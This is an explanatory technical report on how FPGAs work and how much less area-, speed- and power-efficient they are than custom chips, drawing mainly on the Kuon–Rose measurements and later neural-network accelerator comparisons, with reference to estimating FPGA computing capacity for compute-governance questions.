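# How much less efficient FPGAs are than custom chips, and how much general-purpose computing they could supply

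## How an FPGA computes, and why that costs silicon, speed and power

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the owner can configure after manufacture. Engineers use FPGAs in cell phone base stations, network switches and data centers, and to test new chip designs before paying for fabrication. If processors and AI accelerators carried built-in controls on their use and FPGAs did not, someone could configure FPGAs into processors of their own choice. How much computing they would get depends on how many FPGAs exist and how much performance each one loses by being configurable. That loss comes from the physical way an FPGA computes.

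### Lookup tables, registers and wiring

Digital circuits compute with logic functions, each of which takes a few bits and outputs one. In an ordinary chip, a small group of transistors forms a gate that computes the function. An FPGA instead uses a lookup table (LUT), a small memory that holds the output for every combination of inputs.

Take two inputs, A and B. They have four combinations, so the table needs four memory cells:

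| A | B | Cells for "exactly one is 1" (XOR) | Cells for "both are 1" (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B control a multiplexer, a selector switch that connects one of the four cells to the output. If A is 1 and B is 0, the multiplexer selects the third cell. The output is then 1 if the cells hold the XOR table and 0 if they hold the AND table. The circuit is the same in both cases except for the contents of the cells. Two such tables side by side can add A and B, since XOR gives the sum digit and AND gives the carry.

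A table with K inputs needs 2<sup>K</sup> memory cells, so each extra input doubles the memory. Larger tables hold more logic, so signals pass through fewer of them between input and output, but they also waste more memory when some inputs go unused. *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture* (Boutros and Betz, 2023) cites research that found the best compromise between area and speed at four to six inputs. In one commercial set of test circuits, 64% of the tables in a six-input design still used fewer than six inputs. To reduce this waste, Altera, one of the two largest FPGA makers, introduced the adaptive logic module (ALM), whose six-input table can split into two smaller ones.

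A lookup table's output depends only on its current inputs, so each table sits beside one or more registers that store results. Each register holds one bit and takes a new value at each clock tick. Between ticks, signals travel from registers through tables and wires to the next registers. The slowest of these paths, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. If a signal takes 10 nanoseconds to travel it, the circuit cannot run faster than 100 MHz.

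The tables and registers are grouped into clusters, which sit in a grid with channels of metal wire running between them. The factory lays down all the wire, and the owner chooses only which pieces to connect. Where channels cross, switches let a signal turn left or right or go straight on, and other switches bring it into a cluster. In most recent FPGAs, each switch is a multiplexer followed by a buffer, a small amplifier that drives the next stretch of wire.

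The configuration memory stores every table entry and switch setting in static memory cells, which have five or six transistors each and are spread across the chip. Most of these cells control the wiring, and most of the rest hold the contents of lookup tables, according to *FPGA Architecture*, a survey by Kuon, Tessier and Rose (2008). To produce the settings, a designer describes the circuit in a hardware description language. Software then translates the description into tables and registers, assigns each one a place on the grid and finds routes between them. The chip loads the resulting file, called a bitstream, in less than a second, and loading a different bitstream gives it a different circuit.

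Tables, registers and programmable wiring make up the soft logic. Modern FPGAs also contain hard blocks, which are fixed circuits for functions that many designs need, such as memories, multipliers and sometimes whole processors. Hard blocks can save a lot of area. Boutros and Betz compared several ways of building a memory of 2,048 words, 72 bits each, on an Altera Stratix IV. A single hard memory block took 0.22 square millimeters, while registers and soft logic took 68.8, or about 313 times as much. The hard block fit this memory perfectly, though, and a hard block that a circuit cannot use is wasted silicon. Hard blocks also have to connect to the programmable wiring, and those connections take up 35% of the area of an 8-kilobit memory block, against 5% for a 256-kilobit one.

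### Standard-cell and full-custom chips

FPGAs are usually compared with application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips manufactured for one fixed design. Most ASICs use standard cells. As with an FPGA, the designer describes the circuit in a hardware language, but the software then assembles it from a library of pre-drawn gates and draws the metal wires between them. The chip has no programmable switches or configuration memory, and it contains only the wires its circuit needs.

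In a full-custom design, engineers draw the key circuits by hand, transistor by transistor. Makers of fast commercial processors do this for the most important parts. According to earlier studies cited in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007), full-custom designs are three to eight times as fast as comparable standard-cell designs and 14.5 times as dense, and they use between a third and a tenth of the power.

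Multiplying these figures by the gap between FPGAs and standard cells would be a mistake, because they come from separate studies and describe something close to the best that hand design can achieve, not the average over a whole processor. An FPGA penalty of a few tens, multiplied by 14.5, would give several hundred, yet Wong, Betz and Rose (2011) found complete processor cores only 17 to 27 times larger on an FPGA than in custom silicon. Still, the ratio depends on which kind of chip the FPGA is compared with, above all for speed.

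Boutros and Betz point out that FPGA makers also use full-custom layouts for the logic blocks and programmable wiring. The overhead therefore remains even after hand optimization, and a better design team could not remove it with more careful layout.

### Where the silicon goes

Kuon and Rose give a simple estimate of the overhead from structure alone. Their group had earlier designed an FPGA similar to the Virtex-E, a commercial family from Xilinx (now part of AMD). In their model of it, the lookup tables and registers fill just 3.4% of the area of a logic cluster and its neighboring wiring. Nearly all the rest is there to make the connections programmable. If a standard-cell chip needs about as much area for the same logic as the tables and registers do, then

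area ratio ≥ 100 / 3.4 ≈ 29.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumption. A four-input table needs sixteen memory cells and a multiplexer even where a standard-cell design would need only a gate or two, which suggests that the true ratio is higher. But standard-cell chips also have area without logic. Kuon and Rose aimed to fill only 85% of the cell rows in theirs to leave room for the wires, which lowers the ratio a little. The estimate is therefore not the strict lower bound that the formula suggests, but it is close to the average ratio of 35 that they measured on real circuits without hard blocks.

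An FPGA has so much wiring because the maker has to lay it down before anyone knows what the circuit will be. A chip with too few wires would fail on demanding designs, so makers include enough for those. An ordinary design leaves much of that wiring idle, but the owner has still paid for the silicon it takes up. Kuon and colleagues describe an experiment in which 88% of the wiring buffers could go into a sleep mode.

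### Why signals travel slowly and use more energy

A transistor used as a switch resists current more than a metal wire does. In FPGAs of the kind Kuon and colleagues survey, its resistance is typically 500 to 1,000 ohms when it is on. It also adds capacitance, so more charge has to flow before the voltage on the wire changes.

The effect compounds along a path. Suppose a signal passes through n bare switches in a row, each with resistance R and each followed by a wire with capacitance C. The charge for all n wires has to pass through the first switch, the charge for n − 1 of them through the next, and so on down the line. The delay is therefore roughly

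RC × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = RC × n(n + 1)/2.

The delay is 1 RC through one switch, 3 RC through two and 10 RC through four. Buffers limit this growth because each one drives its own stretch of wire afresh, so the delay grows only in proportion to the number of switches. But buffers add delay and take up area, and a standard-cell chip can often cover the same distance with one driver and an unbroken strip of metal.

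Signals also have to travel farther. A circuit that covers 29 times the area is more than five times as wide, so its parts are farther apart. Boutros and Betz attribute half or more of the critical-path delay in FPGA applications to programmable wiring, so faster lookup tables alone would not increase the clock speed much.

The same capacitance also increases energy use. Each time a wire goes from 0 to 1, it draws an energy of CV² from the supply, where C is the capacitance and V is the voltage. Longer wires raise C, and so does every switch attached to the wire, including the ones that are off. Changing one bit therefore moves more charge than it would in an ASIC. Kuon and colleagues cite several studies that attribute 60 to 70% of an FPGA's power consumption to the programmable wiring. Part of this is static power, which is lost as current leaks through transistors even when no signal changes.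 Idle wiring leaks too unless the chip can switch it off.

### The three ratios

Comparisons between FPGAs and fixed chips mostly come down to three numbers:

- The **area ratio** is the silicon area of the FPGA version of a circuit divided by the area of the fixed version.
- The **delay ratio** is the critical-path delay of the FPGA version divided by that of the fixed version. A delay ratio of 3 means a clock one third as fast.
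- The **dynamic power ratio** is the switching power of the FPGA version divided by that of the fixed version when both do the same work in the same time.

Kuon and Rose met the condition in the last definition by simulating both versions at 33 MHz, a speed that all their circuits could reach on either kind of chip. If each version had run at its own top speed, the slower FPGA would have looked more efficient because it was doing less work in the same time. Since both versions take equal time, the ratio also applies to switching energy per task, but it excludes leakage.

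The area and delay penalties multiply when an FPGA has to match a fixed chip's throughput, the amount of work it finishes per second. If the FPGA version takes A times the silicon and runs D times slower, each copy does 1/D of the work per second. Matching the fixed chip then takes D copies running in parallel, which occupy A × D times the silicon. Kuon and Rose's averages for soft logic are 35 for area and 3.4 for delay, which multiply to 119, so a square millimeter of soft logic does less than 1% of the work of a square millimeter of standard cells.

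Kuon and Rose call 119 a minimum because it assumes that the work divides perfectly among the copies. A search through a list of encryption keys divides this way, since each copy can search its own part of the list. But if every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, extra FPGAs don't help, and the job takes D times as long. The dynamic power ratio needs no such multiplication because it already compares equal work in equal time.

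### A circuit for the task, or a processor that runs programs

So far the comparison has been between two versions of the same circuit. But the owner of an FPGA also has to choose the circuit, and that choice can matter as much as the silicon.

One option is to turn the task directly into a circuit. For example, computing ax³ + bx² + cx + d as ((ax + b)x + c)x + d takes three multiplications and three additions. A direct circuit can have three multipliers and three adders in a line, with registers between them. A new x enters at every clock tick and, once the line is full, a result leaves at every tick.

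The other option is to configure the FPGA as a processor, known as a soft processor, and write the polynomial as a program. The processor has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it, collect the numbers, send them through a shared arithmetic unit and store the result. Most of this activity is not arithmetic, but it lets the same circuit run any program that fits in memory.

A processor can be far less efficient than a dedicated circuit because it is general-purpose. Boutros and Betz compare the two for evaluating a third-degree polynomial on a Stratix IV FPGA. Nios II, Altera's soft processor, had one fiftieth of the dedicated circuit's performance, used 130 times the energy and took up twice as many lookup tables, so the dedicated circuit did about a hundred times as much work per lookup table. This small, repetitive calculation is close to ideal for a dedicated circuit, and Nios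 II is a modest processor that handles one instruction at a time. The gap would probably be much narrower on a program full of branches and irregular memory accesses.

A soft processor thus loses efficiency both to the programmable wiring and to executing instructions. A hard processor, one manufactured directly in silicon, loses efficiency only to the instructions. An FPGA can therefore beat a hard processor at some tasks when it is configured as a direct circuit, which executes no instructions. In another comparison by Boutros and Betz, a direct circuit for a signal filter took up 2% of a Stratix IV and handled 510 million samples per second, while the faster of two Texas Instruments signal processors handled 3.2 million. The FPGA also processed 7.7 times as many samples per joule as the more energy-efficient of the two processors. A soft processor has no such advantage, since a hard processor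 can run the same instructions without the programmable wiring.

Someone who wants to get around controls on other chips would face the same choice. For a single well-defined job, such as running one neural network, a direct circuit avoids the overhead of instructions, but it may take weeks to design and needs more design work whenever the job changes. Anyone who wants an operating system, compilers and existing software needs a processor, and has to build it out of soft logic unless the FPGA already has a hard one.

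## The same circuits built both ways: the Kuon–Rose measurements

The averages of 35 for area and 3.4 for delay come from an experiment that Kuon and Rose ran at the University of Toronto, presented at a conference in 2006 and published in revised form in 2007. Engineers had long known that programmable chips were inefficient, but estimates of the silicon area they needed ranged from about 7 to 88 times that of custom chips.

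### Earlier estimates

Rose had helped make one of the first estimates, in a 1992 textbook written with Brown, Francis and Vranesic. They estimated that FPGAs had between a twelfth and an eighth of the logic density of mask-programmable gate arrays and ran at about a third of the speed. A mask-programmable gate array has its transistors already in place, and the factory adds metal wiring to turn them into the customer's circuit. The textbook based these figures on the largest gate counts available in each technology and on anecdotal reports of clock speeds. Kuon and Rose suspect that the gate counts for FPGAs were too high.

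A 1986 comparison of five circuits found that standard-cell versions were 33 to 62% smaller and 9 to 13% faster than gate-array versions. Kuon and Rose combine these figures with those comparing FPGAs to gate arrays, and get an area ratio of 12 to 38 and a delay ratio of 3.3 to 3.5 for FPGAs against standard cells. (The percentages they cite give an upper end of about 32 for area, not 38, since 12 / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 32.) They consider the area range unreliable.

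Zuchowski and colleagues (2002) compared one lookup table with one ASIC gate, rather than comparing whole circuits. They found that the table was 12 to 14 times slower and used over 500 times the dynamic power, and that gates were about 45 times denser on an ASIC. But a lookup table doesn't replace a fixed number of gates. A four-input table might hold a function that would otherwise take ten gates, or it might hold a single AND. Assuming five gates per table instead of ten doubles the density ratio. The delay comparison makes FPGAs look too slow because a signal in an ASIC often has to pass through several gates to do what one table does.

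Wilton and colleagues (2005) compared only one real circuit, the control logic of an interface for testing chips. It was 88 times larger in programmable logic than in standard cells, but only twice as slow. Their programmable logic was a small block meant for use inside other chips, not a commercial FPGA.

Compton and Hauck got the lowest area ratio, 7.2. They built circuits from eight fields, including radar and image processing, on a Xilinx Virtex-II and in standard cells. The FPGA was made on a 150 nm process and the standard cells on a 180 nm one, so they scaled the areas before comparing them. They thought the Virtex-II's hard multipliers and memories explained much of the low ratio.

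These groups were hardly measuring the same thing, since they used different kinds of fixed chip and different units of logic. Only Compton and Hauck counted the FPGA's hard blocks in its favor. Kuon and Rose wanted to compare many circuits within one process generation and account for the hard blocks separately.

### One set of circuits, two chips

Kuon and Rose took circuits written in a hardware description language and used software to build each one twice, once for an Altera Stratix II FPGA and once in standard cells from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Both versions used 90 nm technology and ran at 1.2 volts.

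The 2006 version lists 23 circuits, which Kuon and Rose collected from OpenCores, a public library of hardware designs, and from projects at their university. The circuits include encryption circuits, error-correcting decoders, digital filters, an Ethernet controller, two small processors and a ray tracer. The smallest uses 68 adaptive lookup tables (ALUTs), each half of an ALM, and the largest uses 16,544.

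Kuon and Rose used a different program to translate circuit descriptions for each chip, because no single program available to them did it well for both. Two programs can interpret the same description differently, so Kuon and Rose compared the number of registers in the two results and threw out any circuit where the counts differed by more than 5%. They allowed small differences because some are sensible. For example, an extra register adds little to the size of an FPGA design, so these designs often use one register for each state of a control circuit. The check is crude, since two programs can agree on the registers and still build different logic between them.

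Altera's own software did almost all the work of implementing the circuits on the FPGA. It starts the placement from a random number that affects the final clock speed, so Kuon and Rose ran the whole process five times per circuit and kept the fastest result. They also confined each circuit to a rectangle and set the software to pack it tightly, as would be necessary on a nearly full chip.

The standard-cell side took more steps. Kuon and Rose first gave the software impossible targets, a 2 GHz clock and zero area, to make it produce as fast a circuit as it could. They then ran it again with the clock speed it had reached as the target, which let it shrink the parts that did not limit the speed. They added scan chains, the extra circuitry that ASIC makers use to find manufacturing defects. (An FPGA user's circuit needs none, because the FPGA's maker tests the chip before selling it.) The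 software then placed the cells, routed the connections through seven layers of metal and calculated delays from the finished wires. Kuon and Rose had too many circuits to tune each one by hand for either chip.

Altera gave Kuon and Rose the unpublished silicon area of each type of FPGA block, including the wiring around it, on the condition that they publish only ratios. To measure a circuit's FPGA area, they added up the areas of the blocks it used and ignored the rest of the chip. They counted partly used blocks in full, so storing a single bit in the largest memory block, which holds 589,824 bits, added the whole block's area to the total.

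Kuon and Rose compared the delay of ASICs with that of both the fastest and the slowest FPGAs. FPGA makers test finished chips and sell the faster ones as a higher speed grade. ASIC makers generally do not sort their chips, so they have to design for the slowest one the factory might produce. The fastest FPGAs show what a buyer can get, but the slowest ones give a fairer comparison of the two technologies.

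The power comparison needed realistic inputs, because a wire uses switching energy only when its signal changes. In 2006 Kuon and Rose had suitable test inputs for only five of the 23 circuits. For the others they made the unrealistic assumption that every wire switches equally often, but they found no consistent bias when they tried both methods on the same circuits.

### What they found

The 2007 averages, grouped by the hard blocks that each circuit used, are:

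| FPGA divided by ASIC | Logic only | With DSP blocks | With memories | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 35 | 25 | 33 | 18 |
| Delay, fastest FPGAs | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Delay, slowest FPGAs | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Dynamic power | 14 | 12 | 14 | 7.1 |

The area ratio for logic-only circuits ranged from 17 to 54, so the average can be wrong by a factor of two for a particular circuit.

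The columns contain different circuits, so comparing them is a risky way to measure the savings from hard blocks. Kuon and Rose made a better comparison by building six circuits that multiply, each with and without hard blocks. Their 2006 area ratios average 48 when the multipliers are made of soft logic and 28 when the software may use DSP blocks. The saving depended heavily on the circuit. The ratio fell from 44 to 13 for a circuit that solves a differential equation, but only from 55 to 45 for one called molecular. It rose from 55 to 61 for an error-correcting decoder, because the decoder multiplies 5-bit numbers and the smallest multiplier in a DSP block takes 9-bit ones. In general, the more of a circuit's area was in DSP blocks, the lower its area ratio was (a correlation of −0.87).

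The average of 18 for circuits with both kinds of block is less reliable than the 35, because only three circuits in the 2006 list used both, and their area ratios were 9.8, 25 and 36.

### Why hard blocks save area but hardly any time

A hard multiplier is nearly the same circuit as a multiplier in an ASIC, with programmable connections around it. Using one in place of a few hundred lookup tables saves area, and also saves switching energy because the wires are shorter.

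The clock speed, however, depends only on the slowest path. A faster multiplier helps if that path runs through it, and if the trip to the multiplier and back does not use up the time saved. Kuon and Rose looked into the circuits that gained nothing and found several causes:

- The molecular circuit needs more multipliers than the FPGA had DSP blocks for. The software built the remaining ones from soft logic, and the slowest path went through one of those.
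- Two decoders multiply numbers of only 5 and 8 bits, which soft logic already does fairly fast. DSP blocks sit at fixed places on the chip, and the extra wiring to reach them can cancel the gain. In the 2006 results, one decoder's delay ratio rose from 2.2 to 2.7.
- Two circuits multiply 32-bit numbers, while the DSP blocks combine into 36-bit multipliers. These circuits also do two multiplications in a row with no register between them, and soft logic turned out to handle that about as well.

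Kuon and Rose expected a larger set of circuits to include more that gained speed, especially if designers had written the circuits with the DSP blocks in mind. But when they plotted the delay ratio against the share of each circuit's area in hard blocks, the ratio did not fall appreciably as that share rose.

### The cost of matching an ASIC's throughput

Imagine a standard-cell circuit of 10 square millimeters that runs at 340 MHz and uses no memories or multipliers. With average ratios, the FPGA version would take up 350 square millimeters and run at 100 MHz. To do as much work per second, the FPGA needs 3.4 copies:

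10 mm² × 35 × 3.4 = 1,190 mm².

This is the same factor of 119. Three copies would fall short, so in practice it would take four, which occupy 1,400 square millimeters. With the slowest FPGAs the ratio would be 35 × 4.6 = 161, and the copies would take up 1,610 square millimeters before rounding up to whole copies. If the circuit resembled the ones that use both memories and DSP blocks, the ratio would be 18 × 3.0 = 54, and the copies would take up 540 square millimeters.

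Power use grows less. If the ASIC used 1 watt for switching, the FPGA copies together would use about 14 watts, or roughly 4 watts each.

Individual circuits differ even more on this combined measure than on area alone. For circuits built only from soft logic, multiplying the area and delay ratios that Kuon and Rose published in 2006 gives values from 52, for a small circuit that computes trigonometric functions, to 242, for the molecular circuit. Including circuits that use hard blocks widens the range, from about 25 for a digital filter to about 251 for the largest circuit in the set. The combined ratio therefore varies by a factor of almost five for soft logic and about ten overall, which a single conversion factor from FPGA silicon to ASIC silicon does not show.

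### How low the area ratio could go

Kuon and Rose also estimated an area ratio of about 4.7 for a circuit that uses every block on a Stratix II. They assumed a ratio of 35 for soft logic, 1 for the large memory blocks and 2 for all other hard blocks. A circuit with exactly the chip's mix of blocks, which FPGA makers probably choose to suit their customers, would waste nothing.

The calculation is a weighted average, but the weights go in the denominator. Let s be the fraction of the FPGA's core that is soft logic, m the fraction in large memories and h the fraction in other hard blocks. An ASIC with the same contents needs s/35 + m + h/2 of the area, so

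area ratio = 1 / (s/35 + m + h/2).

Kuon and Rose could not publish the fraction of the core that each kind of block occupies, but their result of 4.7 limits the possibilities. Soft logic must take up between 61% of the core (if there were no large memories) and 81% (if there were no other hard blocks). For example, if a 100-square-millimeter core had 70 square millimeters of soft logic, 9 of large memories and 21 of other hard blocks, the equivalent ASIC would need 2 + 9 + 10.5 = 21.5 square millimeters, a ratio of 4.7. Soft logic would account for only about a tenth of the ASIC's area, compared with 70% of the FPGA core.

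So the area ratio of 4.7 applies to a circuit made almost entirely of memories and multipliers, in exactly the proportions Altera chose. The ratios of 1 and 2 are also assumptions, not measurements. A ratio of 1 is reasonable for large memories, since the programmable connections take up little of their area. Speed would not improve much either, and with a delay ratio of 3.0, matching an ASIC's throughput would still take about 14 times the silicon.

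Kuon's 2007 doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Navigating the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, repeats the area ratio of 4.7 as one that heavy use of hard blocks could achieve. The measured circuits did not come close to it on average. General-purpose processors look like poor candidates for reaching it, since the two small processors in the 2006 set had area ratios of 25 and 42.

### What could push the ratios up or down

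Counting partly used blocks in full slightly raises the FPGA's measured area. Lookup tables come in clusters of eight ALMs, and some clusters were not full. When Kuon and Rose counted only the ALMs in use, the logic-only area ratio fell from 35 to 32. They call 32 an optimistic lower bound, because software can't fill every cluster and trying to might slow the circuit down.

Ignoring the unused part of the chip has a larger effect in the other direction. FPGAs come in a few fixed sizes. A circuit that fills 60% of the smallest chip it fits on has an effective area ratio of 35 / 0.6 = 58, and the buyer also pays for memories and multipliers that the circuit may not need. Kuon and Rose left this out because they wanted to measure the overhead of programmability itself. The idle parts do matter when estimating how much computing a stock of existing FPGAs could do, because those chips have a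 fixed size and a fixed mix of blocks.

All the circuits were fairly small. Kuon and Rose expected the ratios to shrink for larger ones, because a large ASIC needs bigger buffers for its long wires and empty strips between its sections, while an FPGA already has this overhead. The FPGA's clock network is also built for circuits that fill the chip, so it uses a disproportionate amount of power for a small one. This is plausible, but their results don't show the area ratio falling with size. In their 2006 results, the largest circuit had the highest area ratio, 93, and the smallest had a ratio of 33.

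Kuon and Rose also did not count inputs and outputs. Some chips need so many external connections that the connection pads determine the chip's size, so the extra core area costs nothing. For small chips, the package can also cost more than the silicon. Earlier studies that Kuon and Rose cite found that inputs and outputs use 7 to 14% of dynamic power. Including them would probably lower the power ratio, because these circuits are mostly hard blocks. All of this affects the price of a small chip more than the amount of computing a large one can do.

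The ASIC could have performed better with different choices. STMicroelectronics offered faster transistors that leak more current, but Kuon and Rose had no cell library that used them. They also built both versions for top speed and then compared their power at 33 MHz. An ASIC designed to run at only 33 MHz could have used power-saving techniques, which would have raised the power ratio. A full-custom design would have widened the gap further.

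The ratios also depend on how the FPGA maker balanced area against speed. For the thesis, Kuon wrote a program to choose transistor sizes for many FPGA designs and found useful trade-offs spanning a factor of 2.1 in delay and 2.0 in area. Changing the size of the lookup table was the most useful way to trade one for the other. The area ratio of 35 and the delay ratio of 3.4 belong to one point in that range, and improving one would tend to worsen the other.

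### The missing figure for static power

Kuon and Rose also tried to measure static power, which the dynamic power ratio leaves out. They multiplied the FPGA's total leakage by the fraction of the core that each circuit used. For logic-only circuits, the FPGA leaked 87 times as much as the ASIC with typical silicon at 25 °C, but only 5.4 times as much with worst-case silicon at 85 °C.

Kuon and Rose concluded that neither figure was usable. Designers care mostly about the worst case, so foundries put less effort into getting the typical figures right. But the worst-case data for the standard cells were for a temperature above 85 °C, and they had to correct for this with a factor from simulations of a few cells. The two chips also came from different foundries, since TSMC made the Stratix II. Leakage is very sensitive to the manufacturing process, and one foundry may have been more cautious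 in its worst-case estimate. Chipmakers can also discard the leakiest chips before sale. Dynamic power is much less sensitive to process and temperature, so the choice of foundries affects the ratio of 14 less.

Circuits with a higher area ratio still tended to have a higher static power ratio, with a correlation of about 0.8 under both sets of conditions. Hard blocks that save area should therefore reduce leakage too. But the experiment gives no reliable ratio for total power, which is what an FPGA owner pays for.

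### Why the 2006 and 2007 figures differ

Two sets of figures are in circulation because Kuon and Rose changed their methods between the two versions. The delays here are for the fastest FPGAs:

| FPGA divided by ASIC | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Area, logic only | 40 | 35 |
| Area, with DSP blocks and memories | 21 | 18 |
| Delay, logic only | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Delay, with memories | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Delay, with DSP blocks and memories | 2.1 | 3.0 |
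| Dynamic power, logic only | 12 | 14 |
| Dynamic power, with memories | 9.2 | 14 |
| Dynamic power, with DSP blocks and memories | 9.0 | 7.1 |

The area ratio fell because the circuits were packed more tightly. When a chip is mostly empty, Altera's software doesn't try to save space and spreads a circuit over more clusters than it needs. In 2006, Kuon and Rose counted the full area of these half-empty clusters. For the 2007 version, they used special settings from Altera that imitate a crowded chip.

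The delay ratios for circuits with memories rose because the first comparison, in 2006, used slow memories in the standard-cell ASICs. Kuon and Rose could only get low-power memories for them at the time, and one of the small processors ran no faster in standard cells than on the FPGA. When they used faster memories in 2007, the apparent speed advantage of circuits with memories disappeared.

The rise in the dynamic power ratio from 12 to 14 is harder to explain. The 2006 measurements assumed typical silicon at 25 °C, and the 2007 ones assumed worst-case silicon at 85 °C. That is the most obvious change, but Kuon and Rose say these conditions affect dynamic power much less than leakage, so changes to the circuits may also have contributed.

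Later publications sometimes repeat the 2006 figures or misreport the 2007 ones. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) still gives ratios of 40 and 21 for area and 9 for power, all from the 2006 version. Darvishi (2025), in *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs*, credits the 2007 paper with an area ratio of 5 to 15, but that paper's averages range from 18 to 35. Using 5 for soft logic, where the average is 35, would underestimate the area needed by a factor of seven.

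### Whether the ratios still hold

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on a recent process node, measuring area, delay and power across a varied set of circuits. Most newer work either reuses older ratios or measures only part of the gap. For instance, *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) compares FPGAs and ASICs at 10 nm for neural networks, image processing and cryptography, but takes its area and power ratios from earlier work.

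More recently, Darvishi (2025), in *Pipeline-Stage—Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations*, built a simple 32-bit processor that averaged 493 MHz on a 20 nm FPGA and reached 1.85 GHz in 7 nm standard cells, about 3.7 times as fast. Wiring caused 68% of the critical-path delay on the FPGA and 27% in the ASIC. In the timing-closure paper, Darvishi tested a different design, which included a 32-bit arithmetic unit and a large register file, on the same two process nodes and got 425 MHz on the FPGA and 1.25 GHz in the ASIC, a ratio of 2.9. Both ratios are close to the 3.4 from 2007, even though the ASICs used a much newer process than the FPGAs. They would presumably be lower on equal processes. But two circuits, with no comparison of silicon area, can't show that the gap has narrowed in general.

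It is even less clear whether the area ratio has changed. Zuchowski and colleagues found that the delay of a lookup table relative to a gate stayed roughly constant from 250 nm to 90 nm, while the density ratio varied for reasons they could not identify. Al-Qawasmi and Ye (2025), in *Scaling the Area of Synthesizable FPGA Tiles Across Semiconductor Process Nodes*, generated 1,728 designs for the repeating tile of an FPGA and calculated their areas at 130, 45, 15 and 7 nm. The tiles all shrank by nearly the same factor from one node to the next, but areas predicted from published scaling factors for simple digital circuits were off by as much as 182%. FPGA tiles and other logic can evidently shrink at different rates, and if they do, the area ratio changes with the node. These tiles were made of standard cells, though, and the hand-drawn layouts in commercial FPGAs may scale differently.

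Newer nodes could also widen the speed gap. *Global Is the New Local* (Nikolić, Catthoor and colleagues, 2021) studied FPGA designs at 5 nm and beyond and found that conventional ones may not benefit from the performance improvements of future nodes. If ASICs benefit more, the delay ratio will rise.

The 2007 ratios are therefore still the best available for soft logic in general, but applying them to a 7 nm chip means assuming that these changes roughly cancel out. The closest thing to a repeat of the measurements on newer chips covers only neural-network accelerators.

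## Neural-network accelerators built both ways

A neural-network accelerator consists mostly of multipliers and memories, and FPGAs contain both as hard blocks, so its FPGA-to-ASIC area ratio should be well below the 35 that Kuon and Rose measured for soft logic. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, tested this by building nine accelerators both on an FPGA and in standard cells. The FPGA versions took up 8.7 times the area of the ASIC versions on average, and the ASIC versions computed 4.3 times as fast.

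Each neuron in such a network multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the products. Hardware does this through a series of multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, slide a small grid of weights across an image. With a 3 × 3 grid, each position takes nine multiply-accumulates, and the network repeats this for many grids in many layers. In the experiment's three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, these convolutions account for 92%, 99% and 99.8% of all operations.

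### Three accelerators, three networks

Boutros and colleagues chose three published accelerators that organize the arithmetic very differently. None had public source code, so they wrote all three from scratch:

- **ASU-like**, after a design from Arizona State University, has a block of 14 × 14 × 16 = 3,136 multiply-accumulate units. Each unit keeps the running total for one output value.
- **Intel-DLA-like**, after Intel's Deep Learning Accelerator, has a chain of 48 processing elements that pass the inputs along from one to the next. It uses the Winograd transform, an algebraic shortcut that gets 16 results of a 3 × 3 convolution from 36 multiplications instead of 144, but needs many extra additions.
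- **Chain-NN-like**, after a design from Waseda University, has a single line of 2,304 or 2,904 multipliers, each with its own small weight memory. The original was an ASIC.

Each accelerator had a separate version for each network, with only the circuits that network needs. All versions used 16-bit inputs and 8-bit weights. The FPGA was an Arria 10, a 20 nm chip from Intel (which then owned Altera), and the ASIC versions used 28 nm standard cells from STMicroelectronics. The FPGA and ASIC versions shared the same source code except for their memories, which were exactly the right size on the ASIC but had to use the chip's fixed sizes on the FPGA.

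Intel had not published its block areas, so Boutros and colleagues counted each memory block on the FPGA as 40 ALMs and each DSP block as 33. They estimated the area of an ALM by scaling a published area for a 65 nm FPGA down to 28 nm.

The full ASIC designs were too large to place and route in a reasonable time, so Boutros and colleagues placed and routed smaller versions with an eighth to a quarter of the processing elements. Clock speeds fell to 65 to 74% of the software's first estimate, and the area grew by 5 to 11%. They applied these corrections to the full designs.

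### The measured gap

The speed ratios here are ASIC speed divided by FPGA speed, first with unlimited memory bandwidth and then with one external memory channel that delivers 17 gigabytes per second (GB/s):

| Accelerator | Network | FPGA clock (MHz) | Area ratio | Speed ratio, unlimited memory | Speed ratio, 17 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASU-like | VGG-16 | 266 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| ASU-like | AlexNet | 216 | 11.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
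| ASU-like | ResNet-50 | 258 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Intel-DLA-like | VGG-16 | 339 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Intel-DLA-like | AlexNet | 336 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Intel-DLA-like | ResNet-50 | 345 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Chain-NN-like | VGG-16 | 186 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Chain-NN-like | AlexNet | 197 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Chain-NN-like | ResNet-50 | 188 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Geometric mean | | | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

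With unlimited memory, both versions take the same number of clock cycles, so the speed ratio equals the delay ratio. Multiplying that ratio by each design's FPGA clock gives ASIC clocks of about 960 to 1,180 MHz, a proportionally much narrower range than the FPGA's 186 to 345 MHz. The speed gap therefore depends mostly on how well the design suits the FPGA. The Intel-DLA-like accelerator was the fastest of the three on the FPGA and roughly the slowest in standard cells. Boutros and colleagues attribute its small gap to its chain of processing elements, which needs only short connections and so avoids much of the slow programmable wiring. The Chain-NN-like design filled about three quarters of the FPGA's soft logic, which probably stretched its critical paths.

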